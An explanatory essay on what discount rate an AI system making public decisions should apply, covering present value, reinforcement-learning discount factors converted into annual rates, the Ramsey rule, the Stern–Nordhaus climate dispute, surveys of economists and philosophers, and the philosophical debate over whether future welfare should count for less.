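# What Discount Rate Should an AI System Acting for Society Apply?

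## Discount rates, discount factors and where an AI system has them

A discount rate is the percentage by which a cost or benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Households and firms use one, often implicitly, whenever they borrow, save or invest. Governments use a social discount rate to judge measures whose effects last decades. MIT Sloan's *What is a social discount rate?* gives American examples such as putting a cost on a ton of carbon emissions, widening a highway and regulating additional contaminants in drinking water. Such measures usually require spending early and bring much of their benefit late, so the choice of rate can decide whether they go ahead.

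Artificial intelligence has its own discounting tradition. Engineers who train a system by reward give it a discount factor, a number that reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed, and they mostly choose it to make the training work. Nobody needs to reconcile the two traditions when the system plays games or steers a robot arm. But when it prepares or makes public decisions, someone has to decide how much later years should count for its principals, the people it acts for.

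### Present value

The present value of a future cost or benefit is what it is worth today after discounting. For a benefit B that arrives in t years, at a yearly rate r:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

A payment of £1 million due in 100 years is worth about £370,000 today at a discount rate of 1%, about £52,000 at 3%, and about £1,150 at 7%. If the payment is due in ten years, the same rates give £905,000, £744,000 and £508,000, so the highest value is less than twice the lowest. Compounding widens the gap over time, which is why people argue more fiercely about the rate for climate policy than for road repairs.

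The discount rate is easy to confuse with the discount factor. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* defines the factor as the most consumption that society should give up today to gain one unit at a later date. The rate is the speed at which the factor falls as that date moves further into the future, so a higher rate means lower factors. At a rate of 3%, the factor for a date 100 years away is 0.052.

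Most projects pay out over many years, so the analyst discounts each year's net benefit and adds up the results. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury on its guidance for appraising public projects, Freeman and Groom (2026) identify three assumptions behind this method. Doubling a project must double its present value. Two projects together must be worth the sum of their separate values. The analyst must also be able to list the possible outcomes and give each a probability. The first two assumptions can fail for very large projects, because of economies of scale or because the projects affect one another. The third fails when nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to what may happen, and Freeman and Groom name extreme climate outcomes and catastrophic disruption from AI as possible cases. They argue that discounting is unsuitable in such cases,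 whatever the rate, but add that analysts too often claim the odds are unknowable when they are only hard to estimate.

Discounting is separate from inflation. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) warns against combining the two, as businesses sometimes do in their calculations. Public appraisals normally express every amount in constant prices and then apply a discount rate that excludes inflation.

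### Discounting money and discounting welfare

Much of the dispute about discounting comes from using the word for two practices. One is discounting consumption, which in this literature includes things without a market price, such as clean air and safety. The other is discounting welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Broome (1994) argued in *Discounting the Future* that economists who defend discounting usually mean the first, while philosophers who condemn it usually mean the second. He also argued that one can consistently discount consumption while giving later welfare its full weight.

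Suppose consumption per person grows by 2% a year for a century. People will then be about seven times richer, so an extra £100 will do less for them than it does for someone today. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to consumption, it will do about a seventh as much. A planner who cares equally about both generations should therefore discount money at roughly 2% a year, without discounting anyone's welfare. Heal, in *Discounting*, calls the rate on money the consumption discount rate and the rate on welfare the utility discount rate, or pure rate of time preference. In the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, the rate on money (r) is the sum of the pure rate of time preference (δ) and an allowance for growing wealth (ηg).

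Economists work in money because prices are observable, while measuring everyone's well-being at every date is hopeless in practice. Broome accepts this shortcut but notes that a market price shows only how one person values wine against an hour of leisure, not how one person's wine compares with another person's leisure. This limit does not matter if the same people bear a project's costs and receive its benefits. Over a century they are mostly different people, so for the longest projects a discount rate taken from the market omits the comparison between one group's costs and the other's benefits.

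The distinction also causes trouble in practice. Under British guidance, analysts measure many health effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a unit of welfare. Freeman and Groom explain that analysts discount QALYs at 1.5%, leaving out the 2 percentage points that the 3.5% rate for money includes for rising incomes. At 1.5%, a QALY gained 30 years from now counts for 64% of one gained today. An analyst who converts it into pounds at today's price and then applies the 3.5% rate gets 36%. The two methods give the same result only if the analyst also raises the money value of a QALY by about 2% a year. Participants in Freeman and Groom's expert panels were unclear whether the lower rate covered only QALYs or also money values attached to health, and an AI system working from the same wording would have to guess.

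### How a learning system discounts

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the consequences of its actions. For example, a system that runs a reservoir receives a description of the situation at each step, called the state, which covers the water level, season and forecast. It selects an action, such as how much water to release. It then receives a reward, a number its designers define, perhaps the value of the water delivered minus any flood damage, and the state changes. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and learning consists of adjusting the policy to increase total reward. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

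Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists and reinforcement learning researchers use words such as "agent", "model" and "policy" to mean different things. An economist's model specifies preferences, beliefs, constraints and a kind of equilibrium. In reinforcement learning, a model consists of a law for how states follow one another and a reward function. A policy is the learned rule, whereas an economist might take the word to mean a government measure.

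"Total reward" hides a difficulty, because a reservoir has no last day. A policy that earns 1 unit a day for ever and a policy that earns half a unit a day for ever both add up to infinity, so the totals cannot rank them. The common remedy is to multiply reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, the better policy now totals 100 and the worse one 50. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives a rule of thumb that rewards still matter much up to about 1/(1−γ) steps away. This distance is called the effective horizon, and for γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The weight on rewards falls gradually with distance. A reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%.

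The reservoir itself doesn't determine γ. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, describes γ as mostly a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training for computational convenience. Yet two systems with different values of γ may learn different best policies for the same task. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that γ expresses what the user values, although designers seldom present it that way, and that under the usual methods the user can see its effect only by having a second system trained with another value. The paper proposes learning policies for a range of values at once and letting the user choose. This would make the choice explicit, but for a public system it would also raise the question of who the user is, since the official operating it and the people downstream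 may want different things.

### Converting a discount factor into a yearly rate

A discount factor says nothing about years until someone supplies the length of a step. Standard reinforcement learning leaves this out altogether: as *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) notes, the mathematics counts decisions and ignores the time that passes between them. The conversion is short. If a step lasts Δ years, a year contains 1/Δ steps, and over that year the weight on reward falls to γ^(1/Δ). Setting this equal to 1/(1 + r) gives

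γ = (1 + r)^(−Δ), or, going the other way, r = γ^(−1/Δ) − 1

The second form yields the implied annual rate, the yearly discount rate that a given γ amounts to.

| Length of a step | γ that matches 3% a year | Implied annual rate when γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon when γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.9709 | 1.0% | 100 years |
| One month | 0.9975 | 12.8% | 8.3 years |
| One week | 0.99943 | 69% | 1.9 years |
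| One day | 0.99992 | about 3,800% | 100 days |

If the system acts once a year, a discount factor of 0.99 per step thus amounts to a discount rate of about 1% a year, close to what a climate economist might use. If it acts once a day, the same factor makes a benefit a year away count for less than 3% of the same benefit now.

Rivers and power grids run continuously, so the designer of a digital controller must choose the length of its time steps, as De Asis and Sutton (2024) observe in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*. Tallec and colleagues show that shortening the steps without changing γ shortens the effective horizon in real time. A controller with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of ten seconds if it acts ten times a second, but only two seconds if it acts fifty times a second. Their correction uses the formula above in other notation, raising γ to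 the power of the step length to keep the horizon constant in real time. They also multiply the reward by the step length so that shorter steps do not inflate the total. An engineer who moves the reservoir system from daily to hourly decisions without this correction cuts its horizon to 1/24 of its former length, probably unintentionally.

Some authors, including Tannira and Bettencourt, quote −ln γ, the continuously compounded rate per step. Once this is divided by Δ, the difference is trivial at low rates (2.96% against 3%) but enormous at the rates in the bottom row of the table. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* and other works in the field cause worse confusion by calling γ itself the discounting rate, since a high γ means patience and economists take a high rate to mean impatience.

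The formula also doesn't specify what is being discounted, because the implied annual rate applies to whatever the reward measures. If the reward counts pounds, the result is a discount rate on money, comparable with the rates that treasuries publish. If it counts QALYs or another unit of welfare, the result is a rate of pure time preference. Suppose that γ implies a rate of 3% a year, that incomes grow by 2% a year, and that the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income, as before. A system rewarded in welfare then discounts money at about 5% a year, while a system rewarded in pounds discounts it at 3%, so two ministries could use the same γ and value future money quite differently.

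### Three places for a time preference

An AI system acting for society can have a time preference in the discount factor used to train it, in the discount rate used in its analyses, and in how its advice weighs present against future outcomes.

The training discount factor directly affects public outcomes when the system acts step by step, as the reservoir controller does. The link is much looser for a language model. Engineers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, but a step is typically a fragment of text or a turn in a conversation, and γ controls how far back credit for a good answer extends to earlier words. These steps have no length in years, so γ can't be converted to an annual discount rate. A language model trained with γ = 1, meaning no discounting, could still give pension advice that puts very little weight on the future.

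The discount rate in an analysis is the most visible of these settings. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) describes a British process in which officials adjust the costs and benefits of shortlisted options with a prescribed discount rate. An AI system preparing such an appraisal calculates present values using the rate in its instructions, and anyone who opens the spreadsheet can see and change that rate. If the instructions give no rate, the system has to supply one, and the reader should ask where it came from.

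An AI system can favour the near or the far future in its advice without stating a discount rate. The system may do so through the order in which it lists options, the year at which it stops listing consequences, or a readiness to recommend whatever brings results soonest. This tendency can come from the model's training text or from the preferences of the people who rated its answers, without anyone having chosen it. People can detect it only by giving the system many choices and looking for a pattern.

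These settings can disagree within one system. Suppose a coastal council is considering a flood barrier that costs £10 million now and will prevent a £50 million loss in 60 years. The prevented loss is worth £27.5 million today at a 1% discount rate but £8.5 million at 3%, and the benefit exceeds the cost only at rates below about 2.7%. The council tells its AI system to use 1%, and the spreadsheet shows a large surplus. In the covering note, the system might still steer councillors towards resurfacing roads because residents will notice the difference by spring. If the council builds the barrier and lets the system run the gates, a controller trained on hourly steps with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of about four days, which is too short to account for wear on the machinery.

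The settings can also combine. A designer might supply rewards that an economist has converted into present values at 3%, and then train the system with a γ equivalent to another 3%. The combined rate is about 6.1%, which reduces the present value of the £1 million due in 100 years from £52,000 to £2,700.

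## The Ramsey rule and the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus

The coastal council's flood barrier passes at a discount rate of 1% and fails at 3%, so the council needs a reason for choosing one rate over the other. Economists often base the choice on the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth of consumption per person and η is the speed at which an extra pound loses value as people grow richer. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out the theory behind the rule in 1928. In 2006 and 2007 the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus applied the rule to climate change. Stern got 1.4% and wanted deep emission cuts at once, while Nordhaus got 5.5% and wanted a slow start.

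### Deriving the rule

Imagine a planner who judges policies by adding up people's welfare, now and in every future year. Let c_t stand for consumption per person in year t, and U(c_t) for the welfare it brings. The planner may mark down later welfare at a yearly rate δ, so the total is

W = U(c₀) + e^(−δ) U(c₁) + e^(−2δ) U(c₂) + e^(−3δ) U(c₃) + …

The term e^(−δt) does the same work as 1/(1 + δ)^t but with continuous compounding, which makes the algebra below exact.

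The planner also needs to know how much welfare an extra pound adds. Economists usually assume that this amount, the marginal utility of consumption c, equals c^(−η). A 1% rise in consumption then lowers the value of an extra pound by about η%, whether people start out rich or poor.

Now suppose that a small project costs each person one pound today and pays back in year t. Giving up the pound costs c₀^(−η) in welfare. Each pound that comes back adds c_t^(−η), which the planner multiplies by e^(−δt) because it comes later. Dividing the gain by the loss gives the value of a year-t pound in today's pounds:

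e^(−δt) × (c_t / c₀)^(−η)

If consumption grows at a steady rate g, then c_t / c₀ = e^(gt), and the expression becomes

e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

This is a discount factor that falls at a rate of δ + ηg a year, which is the Ramsey rule.

Economists call ηg the wealth effect. With growth of 2% a year, it is 2% if η is 1 and 4% if η is 2. It is negative if the planner expects people to become poorer. If δ is 0.5%, η is 2 and consumption falls by 1% a year, r is −1.5%, so a future pound counts for more than a pound today.

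The same equation also describes saving. If an extra pound saved earns more than δ + ηg, the planner can raise total welfare by saving more, and if it earns less, by saving less. If a society saved as the planner wished, its market return would therefore equal δ + ηg. In real societies the two may differ, and much of the dispute is about which to trust when they do.

The derivation assumes, among other things, that the planner knows the future and that everyone alive in a given year consumes the same amount. Freeman and Groom call the rule's precise form a pragmatic simplification that makes estimation easier.

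### Why η is hard to set

The planner needs η to compare people living at different dates, but the same number determines how it compares rich and poor people living today and how much risk it accepts.

Suppose one person consumes ten times as much as another. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth a tenth as much to the richer person, and if η is 2, it is worth a hundredth as much. A planner who sets η at 2 would take up to £100 from the richer person to give the poorer one £1, which is more redistribution than most governments attempt.

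The value of η determines how averse a planner is to risk. A planner with η at 1 is indifferent to a gamble with an even chance of doubling or halving everyone's consumption. With η at 2, the planner would give up as much as a fifth of all consumption to avoid that gamble, and would refuse any gamble with an even chance of halving consumption, however large the possible gain.

A person can want heavy redistribution and still like taking risks, so evidence about one attitude that η measures is a poor guide to the others. *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2007) puts the plausible range at 1 to 4 when η measures attitudes to risk. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier discussions with values of η from 0.5 to 4, and one study of British behaviour that argued for 1.5 to 2. With growth at 2%, raising η from 1 to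 4 adds six percentage points to the discount rate.

A higher η also has opposing effects on policy. It raises the discount rate in a growing economy, which favours delay, but it puts more weight on outcomes in which climate change leaves people poor, which favours action. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, concluded that a higher η could justify either more or less spending on emission cuts, depending on whether the risk of severe damage outweighs expected growth. The simple Ramsey rule cannot settle this alone because it does not include risk.

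### The two calibrations

In 2005 the British chancellor, Gordon Brown, asked Stern, a former chief economist of the World Bank, to review the economics of climate change. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) concluded that the benefits of strong, early action far outweighed the costs of not acting. This went well beyond what most economists had recommended. Ackerman (2007), in *Debating Climate Economics*, a report for Friends of the Earth that defends Stern, remarks that nothing in Stern's background suggested a radical departure. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied that the Review's conclusion depended on a near-zero δ combined with a particular choice of U.

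| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 1.3% | about 2% |
| Discount rate on money, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of £1 million in 100 years | £249,000 | £4,700 |
| Value today of the council's £50 million loss in 60 years | £21.7 million | £2.0 million |

A benefit 100 years away thus weighs about 53 times as much with Stern's numbers as with Nordhaus's. The council's £10 million barrier is clearly worth building at Stern's rate but a waste of money at Nordhaus's. Drupp and colleagues quote a lower long-run rate of 4.5% for Nordhaus, which follows from the same δ and η if growth slows to 1.5%.

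Stern's 0.1% allowed for the chance that humanity dies out for some unrelated reason, leaving nobody to receive the benefits, as Mintz-Woo (2019) notes in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*. Stern did not regard any of it as impatience.

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues write in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate* that the public argument concentrated on δ. But δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. Raising growth from 1.3% to 2% adds another 0.7 points, and then doubling η adds 2.0. About two thirds of the gap therefore comes from the wealth effect. Someone who agrees with Stern that welfare should count equally whenever it occurs could still prefer a rate above 4% by accepting Nordhaus's growth forecast and his aversion to inequality.

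For a learning system that makes one decision a year and receives its reward in money, Stern's rate gives a discount factor of 0.986 and an effective horizon of 72 years, while Nordhaus's gives 0.948 and 19 years. If the reward measures welfare, the designer should convert only δ, which gives horizons of about 1,000 years for Stern and 68 years for Nordhaus. A designer told to "use the Ramsey rule" could choose any of these four settings.

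### Carbon prices and the pace of cuts

Stern wanted to stabilise greenhouse gases at about 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with about 430 at the time. Weitzman estimated that this would require emission cuts of about 3% a year, starting almost immediately. Stern put the cost at roughly 1% of GDP, which Weitzman thought too low, perhaps by half or more. In most other economic models, the best policy was a "climate policy ramp", with small cuts at first and much larger ones later. On that path concentrations would pass 600 parts per million within a century. Warming would reach about 2.5°C by then, compared with 2°C under Stern's plan, and would continue past 3°C.

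The difference is clearest in the price each side put on emissions. Dasgupta, using figures supplied by Nordhaus, reported a price of about $310 per ton of carbon in the Stern Review's central case and about $13 in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so $310 per ton of carbon is roughly $85 per ton of carbon dioxide.) The $13 came from an earlier calibration of DICE, with η at 1 and δ starting at 3% and falling to about 1% over 300 years. Since both sides used the same η, the comparison isolates δ fairly well. Putting Stern's δ into DICE raised the price from $13 to $150.

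The remaining difference, between $150 and $310, has other causes. Tol and Yohe (2006) accused Stern of counting risk twice and of assuming that societies would remain equally vulnerable to climate damage for two centuries or more. They considered these plain errors but called the low discount rate debatable. Dasgupta also reports that adding a more alarming worst case to DICE, along with Stern's δ, raised the price to $400. The discount rate is therefore the largest single cause of the disagreement over carbon prices, but assumptions about damage can change the price by a factor of two or more.

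Weitzman reduced the whole dispute to one calculation. Suppose the world can spend 1% of GDP now to avoid losing 5% of GDP in a century. GDP grows at g in the meantime while discounting shrinks the benefit at r, so the ratio of benefit to cost is

5 × e^(100(g − r))

The ratio is 4.5 with Stern's numbers and 0.15 with Nordhaus's. Weitzman also tried a "trio of twos" as a rough guess at what most economists would accept. This sets δ and g at 2% and η at 2, which makes r 6% and the ratio about 0.1.

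Setting η to 1 also makes r − g equal to δ, whatever the growth rate. If δ is close to zero, a loss of 5% of GDP in a century counts for nearly as much as a loss of 5% today, even if people have become ten times richer. Weitzman thought that this biased the analysis in favour of early spending. A defender could answer that η = 1 means losing 5% of one's income hurts equally at any income, and that this is about right.

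### Ethics or market returns

Economists call Stern's approach prescriptive and Nordhaus's descriptive. On the prescriptive view, δ and η are ethical choices that a planner must defend with ethical arguments. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, make the same distinction between growth, which is a question of fact, and δ and η, which express a view about fairness between people. Market returns cannot be used to determine what is fair to distant generations, because people not yet born neither save nor borrow.

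Descriptivists start from the left side of the equation. They observe what capital earns and choose δ and η so that the formula reproduces it. One argument for this approach is that the choice belongs to the public rather than to economists. Weitzman criticised Stern, and the economist William Cline before him, for relying on "philosopher-king" judgements instead of trying to infer what the public prefers. Economists do not impose their own taste for apples over oranges on a cost-benefit analysis, and Weitzman saw no reason for them to impose their own patience.

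Descriptivists also argue that a society wanting to help its descendants should first build up ordinary capital and skills, then use the proceeds on the climate. A million pounds invested at 5.5% grows to about £211 million in a century, while a climate project that returns 1.4% a year turns it into £4 million. Dasgupta describes this as the reasoning behind Nordhaus's gradual path. The argument works only if someone makes the investment and successive governments leave it alone for a hundred years. If the present generation spends the money on itself, its descendants suffer the climate damage and have no fund to deal with it. One philosopher surveyed by Nesje and colleagues also objected that the discount rate is the wrong place to account for what capital could have earned elsewhere.

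Market returns are also a limited guide to society's ethics because they constrain only the sum δ + ηg, not δ and η separately. Weitzman points out that when growth is 2%, δ = 2% with η = 2, δ = 1% with η = 2.5, and δ = 0 with η = 3 all give 6%. In Nordhaus's DICE model, the earlier version started with δ at 3% and η at 1, the 2007 version used 1.5% and 2, and the 2016 version used 1.5% and 1.45. At 2% growth these give 5%, 5.5% and 4.4%, a range of about one point, even though δ halved and η doubled before falling back. A planner who expects growth to stop would get 3% from the earliest pair and 1.5% from the later ones, and today's market returns cannot determine which to use.

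There is also more than one market return. In Weitzman's figures, short-term US government debt had earned about 1% a year after inflation, and shares about 7%. The standard theory fails to explain such a large gap. When Weitzman added moderate year-to-year uncertainty about growth to the trio of twos, the theory predicted returns of 5.9% on government debt and 6% on shares. A descriptivist must therefore decide which asset a climate project resembles. If climate damage rises and falls with the size of the economy, as most models assumed, the return on shares is the better match. But Weitzman doubted this assumption, since much of the damage would fall on farming, coasts and natural landscapes, which may be little affected by progress in computing or medicine. If a project's benefits were independent of the economy, the descriptive rate would be about 1%, lower than Stern's.

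Weitzman rejected Stern's parameters but thought Stern might be "more right than wrong", because uncertainty about the discount rate is a reason to use low rates over long periods. He also recommended treating emission cuts mainly as insurance against ruin. His objections therefore count against Stern's reasoning more than Stern's policy. They also leave the descriptive approach with a range of discount rates from 1% to 7%.

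### The saving-rate objection

Both Dasgupta and Weitzman tested Stern's numbers by asking how much a society that believed in them would save. Assume that all growth comes from saving and that the return r never falls. If people save a share s of their income, consumption grows at g = sr. Substituting this into the Ramsey rule gives r = δ + ηsr, and therefore

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

If the return is 4%, δ is 0.1% and η is 1, the optimal saving rate is 97.5%. Dasgupta called this patently absurd, since Britain was saving about 15% of GDP at the time.

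Weitzman took the result as evidence that δ must be well above zero, or else η fairly large. Dasgupta largely accepted δ = 0.1% but thought η was too low. He thought Stern was very egalitarian about when people live but oddly indifferent to inequality between rich and poor, since η = 1 would have the present generation make huge sacrifices for much richer descendants. Raising η to 3 with the same δ lowers the saving rate to 33%. Dasgupta also criticized Stern for not showing how the conclusions changed with η. Stern later tested other values, but Weitzman dismissed the test as half-hearted.

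The objection is weaker than the 97.5% figure suggests. With Nordhaus's numbers and a return of 5.5%, the same formula gives a saving rate of 36%, more than twice the British figure, so the model overstates saving even for calibrations designed to fit the market. It does so because it ignores the tendency of returns to fall as capital accumulates, and because it leaves out new technology, which accounts for much of growth and makes future people richer without any extra saving today. In a reply based on a model of the world economy, Smith found that the revised value of η that Stern adopted later gives an optimal saving rate of 26%, which a society could plausibly achieve. The exercise still shows that a low δ combined with η = 1 requires a large sacrifice from the present generation, and that anyone who wants to keep δ near zero has a reason to consider a higher η.

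### What experts recommend

The well-known participants in the dispute may not represent their profession. In a survey that Weitzman published in 2001, more than 2,000 economists gave discount rates for climate policy between −3% and 27%, with a median of 3%, but he didn't ask for their reasons. To find where the disagreement lay, Drupp and colleagues identified 627 people who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and in 2014 asked them to advise an imaginary international organisation on projects with effects more than 100 years ahead. They received 197 usable responses, 185 of which included numbers.

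Nesje and colleagues later put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. They found 46, of whom 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers.

| Median answer | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Weight on ethics rather than market returns | 70% | 80% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |

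The economists' recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, but 92% of them could accept some rate between 1% and 3%, and about 77% could accept exactly 2%. All but one of the philosophers who answered could also accept 2%. Fewer than a fifth of the economists were comfortable with any rate above 5%. These answers don't quite amount to a rejection of Nordhaus's position, because the question was about benefits already adjusted for risk, and the return on capital that Nordhaus tried to match includes a reward for bearing risk.

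The economists were split on δ. The most common answer was zero, and 38% gave 0.1% or less, close to Stern's position. Some high answers raised the mean to 1.1%. Drupp and colleagues used this spread to dispute a statement by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, that experts broadly agreed on a δ of zero or nearly zero.

About 80% of the economists surveyed wanted both ethics and markets to inform the rate. On average, those who relied only on market returns recommended a rate about two percentage points higher than those who relied only on ethics.

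The experts also departed from the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues combined each economist's own δ, η and growth forecast, the median result was 3%, one point above the median recommendation. Uncertainty and the growing scarcity of nature may explain the gap. Respondents who mentioned uncertainty in their comments recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than others, and those who mentioned scarcity about one point lower. An AI system that applies the simple rule to experts' parameters would therefore tend to produce a higher rate than the experts recommend.

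Philosophers and economists recommended similar rates for different reasons. The philosophers discounted future welfare less, which lowers the rate, but cared slightly more about inequality, which raises it in a growing economy. Their comments differed more. Economists mostly proposed technical additions to the planner's calculation, such as allowances for uncertainty, while many philosophers preferred to reason about rights and duties instead of adding up welfare. One respondent thought nobody was qualified to make such value judgements alone and wanted the rate settled by political deliberation. Nesje and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' recommended rates, but at most 15 philosophers answered, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

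They then put the median views into an updated version of DICE. Both groups' parameters produced a carbon price of just over $200 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 and warming of about 1.4°C by 2100. That price is more than twice Stern's original figure in the same units, even though the economists' median δ is five times Stern's. The researchers who updated the model had also revised parts other than its discounting, so the comparison again shows that the discount rate alone does not determine climate policy.

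DeCanio and colleagues also arrive at 2%, without asking anyone which rate is right. They combine seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, with six climate models, giving 42 combinations. For each policy, they calculate its regret under every combination, meaning how much worse it performs than the best policy for that combination. They then pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which is one designed for a 2% rate. The method appeals to a planner who serves people with conflicting views, but it favours low rates. A steady cost that continues for ever has a present value seven times as large at 1% as at 7%, so the largest regrets tend to come from the low-rate cases.

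The newest survey is from Britain, where Freeman and Groom opened a questionnaire on 19 January 2026 for their review of the Treasury's discount rate. It was aimed mainly at academics, but anyone could respond. They asked for δ, η and growth over the next 10 and 100 years, and whether the government should keep a rate built from social preferences or switch to the social opportunity cost, a rate taken from market returns. A majority favoured keeping the present approach. Because respondents volunteered and were shown the Treasury's current values before answering, their answers may lean towards existing practice.

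Freeman and Groom doubt that anyone can calibrate the Ramsey rule perfectly, so they treat the survey as one source among several and check the rule's result against bond yields and other governments' rates. For a project without risk, their version of the rule gives 1.875%, including an allowance for rare disasters, while British government bonds return about 2% after inflation. The two approaches therefore give nearly the same rate for riskless projects, at least at 2026 yields, but they differ more on how much to add for risk. For an average public project, Freeman and Groom find support for adding about 0.5 percentage points under the social-preference approach and 1.9 under the market approach.

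## Whether later welfare should count for less

The choice of δ alone can determine whether a project passes. With Stern's figures for growth and η, the council's flood barrier breaks even when δ is about 1.4%, so it would narrowly fail at Nordhaus's 1.5%. The right value depends on the moral question of whether the welfare of people living in 60 years matters less than that of people living now.

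### The case for zero

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian philosopher, held that the date of a person's life makes no difference to the value of their happiness. He made an exception only for uncertainty, since we know less about how our actions will affect posterity, or whether there will be any posterity to affect. Ramsey agreed. In his 1928 paper he called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weak imagination. One need not be a utilitarian to think so. John Rawls, perhaps the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the last century, also saw no grounds for pure time preference, as Mogensen (2022) points out in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*

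In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) traced the view that later welfare should count equally to a general principle about moral judgements. We may treat people differently because of a morally relevant property, such as wealth, but not merely because of who they are, which includes when they were born. A planner in 1526 who discounted welfare at 1% a year would have counted one contemporary as heavily as 145 people alive today, solely because people today live later.

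Derek Parfit accepted that many of the usual reasons for discounting have some force, but denied that any of them is about time itself. His *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) examines six of these reasons, and he made the case again with the economist Tyler Cowen in 1992. Each reason concerns something that is only roughly correlated with time, so a fixed yearly rate is a poor substitute for it. Parfit compared time with space, noting that our families mostly live closer to us than strangers do, yet nobody proposes to care less about people by a fixed percentage per yard.

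Predictions about the distant future are often less reliable, which is a good reason to weight outcomes by their probability. But probability does not fall by the same percentage every year, and some outcomes become more likely with time. A drum of buried waste is more likely to leak within 500 years than within 50. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* replies that an analyst can discount for probability and get a positive δ that way. The method covers only events whose likelihood and aftermath are the same whichever policy the government chooses. Extinction may qualify, but an epidemic does not if the policy affects how many people could catch the disease. A δ of this kind measures the chance that a policy will make no difference, so it does not contradict Parfit's claim about time itself.

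Opportunity cost is another common reason given for discounting later welfare. Money that arrives early can earn interest, but welfare often can't. Parfit's example is an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. Nobody can invest next year's enjoyment of the countryside to produce more enjoyment later, so interest rates give no reason to count it for more than the same enjoyment in twenty years.

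A later injury costs less to compensate than an earlier one, but it is just as bad. Suppose a policy will injure someone and £100,000 would fully make up for the injury. At 5% interest, the government must set aside about £95,000 today for an injury next year, but only about £38,000 for one in twenty years. The lower cost matters only if someone will pay the compensation.

Rising incomes are a good reason to discount money, but the Ramsey rule already includes them in the term ηg, so anyone who also uses them to defend a positive δ counts them twice. This reason also does not apply to any descendants who turn out no richer than we are.

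Broome did not take a side on δ in his 1994 paper. His *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* starts from the premise that governments should promote the wellbeing of people who do not yet exist. He also objects that pure time preference makes the weight of a person's welfare depend on when the government happens to be deciding.

### The demands on the present

Arrow found the case for equal treatment reasonable but still concluded that δ must be positive, because equal treatment would require too much sacrifice from the living. An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. A community consumes 100 units a year forever. This year only, it can give up some consumption, and each unit given up adds 0.01 units to consumption in every later year. Each year's welfare is the logarithm of that year's consumption, which corresponds to η = 1.

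Giving up 50 units lowers welfare by 0.69 this year and raises it by 0.005 in each later year, so the total gain exceeds the loss after 139 years. Giving up 99 units instead of 50 lowers this year's welfare by a further 3.9, which the extra gains in later years offset after about 800 years. With an endless future and no discounting, a larger sacrifice is always better, however close the community comes to starving. If δ is 1%, all later years together count for only as much as 100 present ones, and the community does best by giving up nothing.

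Arrow conceded that it is artificial to assume only one generation has the opportunity to invest. But if the same investment is available every year and η is 1.5, a planner who does not discount welfare must still save two thirds of income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation. He very tentatively proposed a δ of about 1%, which makes the discount rate on money just under 3% if incomes grow by 1.2% a year and 4% if they grow by 2%.

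A δ of 1% does little to reduce the burden of saving, although Arrow did not check this. Under the saving formula from the dispute over Stern's numbers, with a return of 4% and η at 1.5, it lowers the saving rate only from 67% to 50%. Lowering the rate to 25% would require a δ of 2.5%. A discount rate protects the present from large sacrifices only while investments yield little. If each unit the community in the example gave up added 0.02 units to later years instead of 0.01, the best sacrifice would be half the year's consumption, even with δ at 1%.

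Parfit objected that people who recoil from such sacrifices believe that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, not that distant suffering matters less. The difference matters when the cost is fixed. Suppose that £10 million can prevent either 10 deaths in 50 years or 40 deaths in 200 years. A δ of 1% favours preventing the 10, although the present generation pays the same in both cases. Capping spending without discounting deaths would limit the sacrifice just as well and favour preventing the 40.

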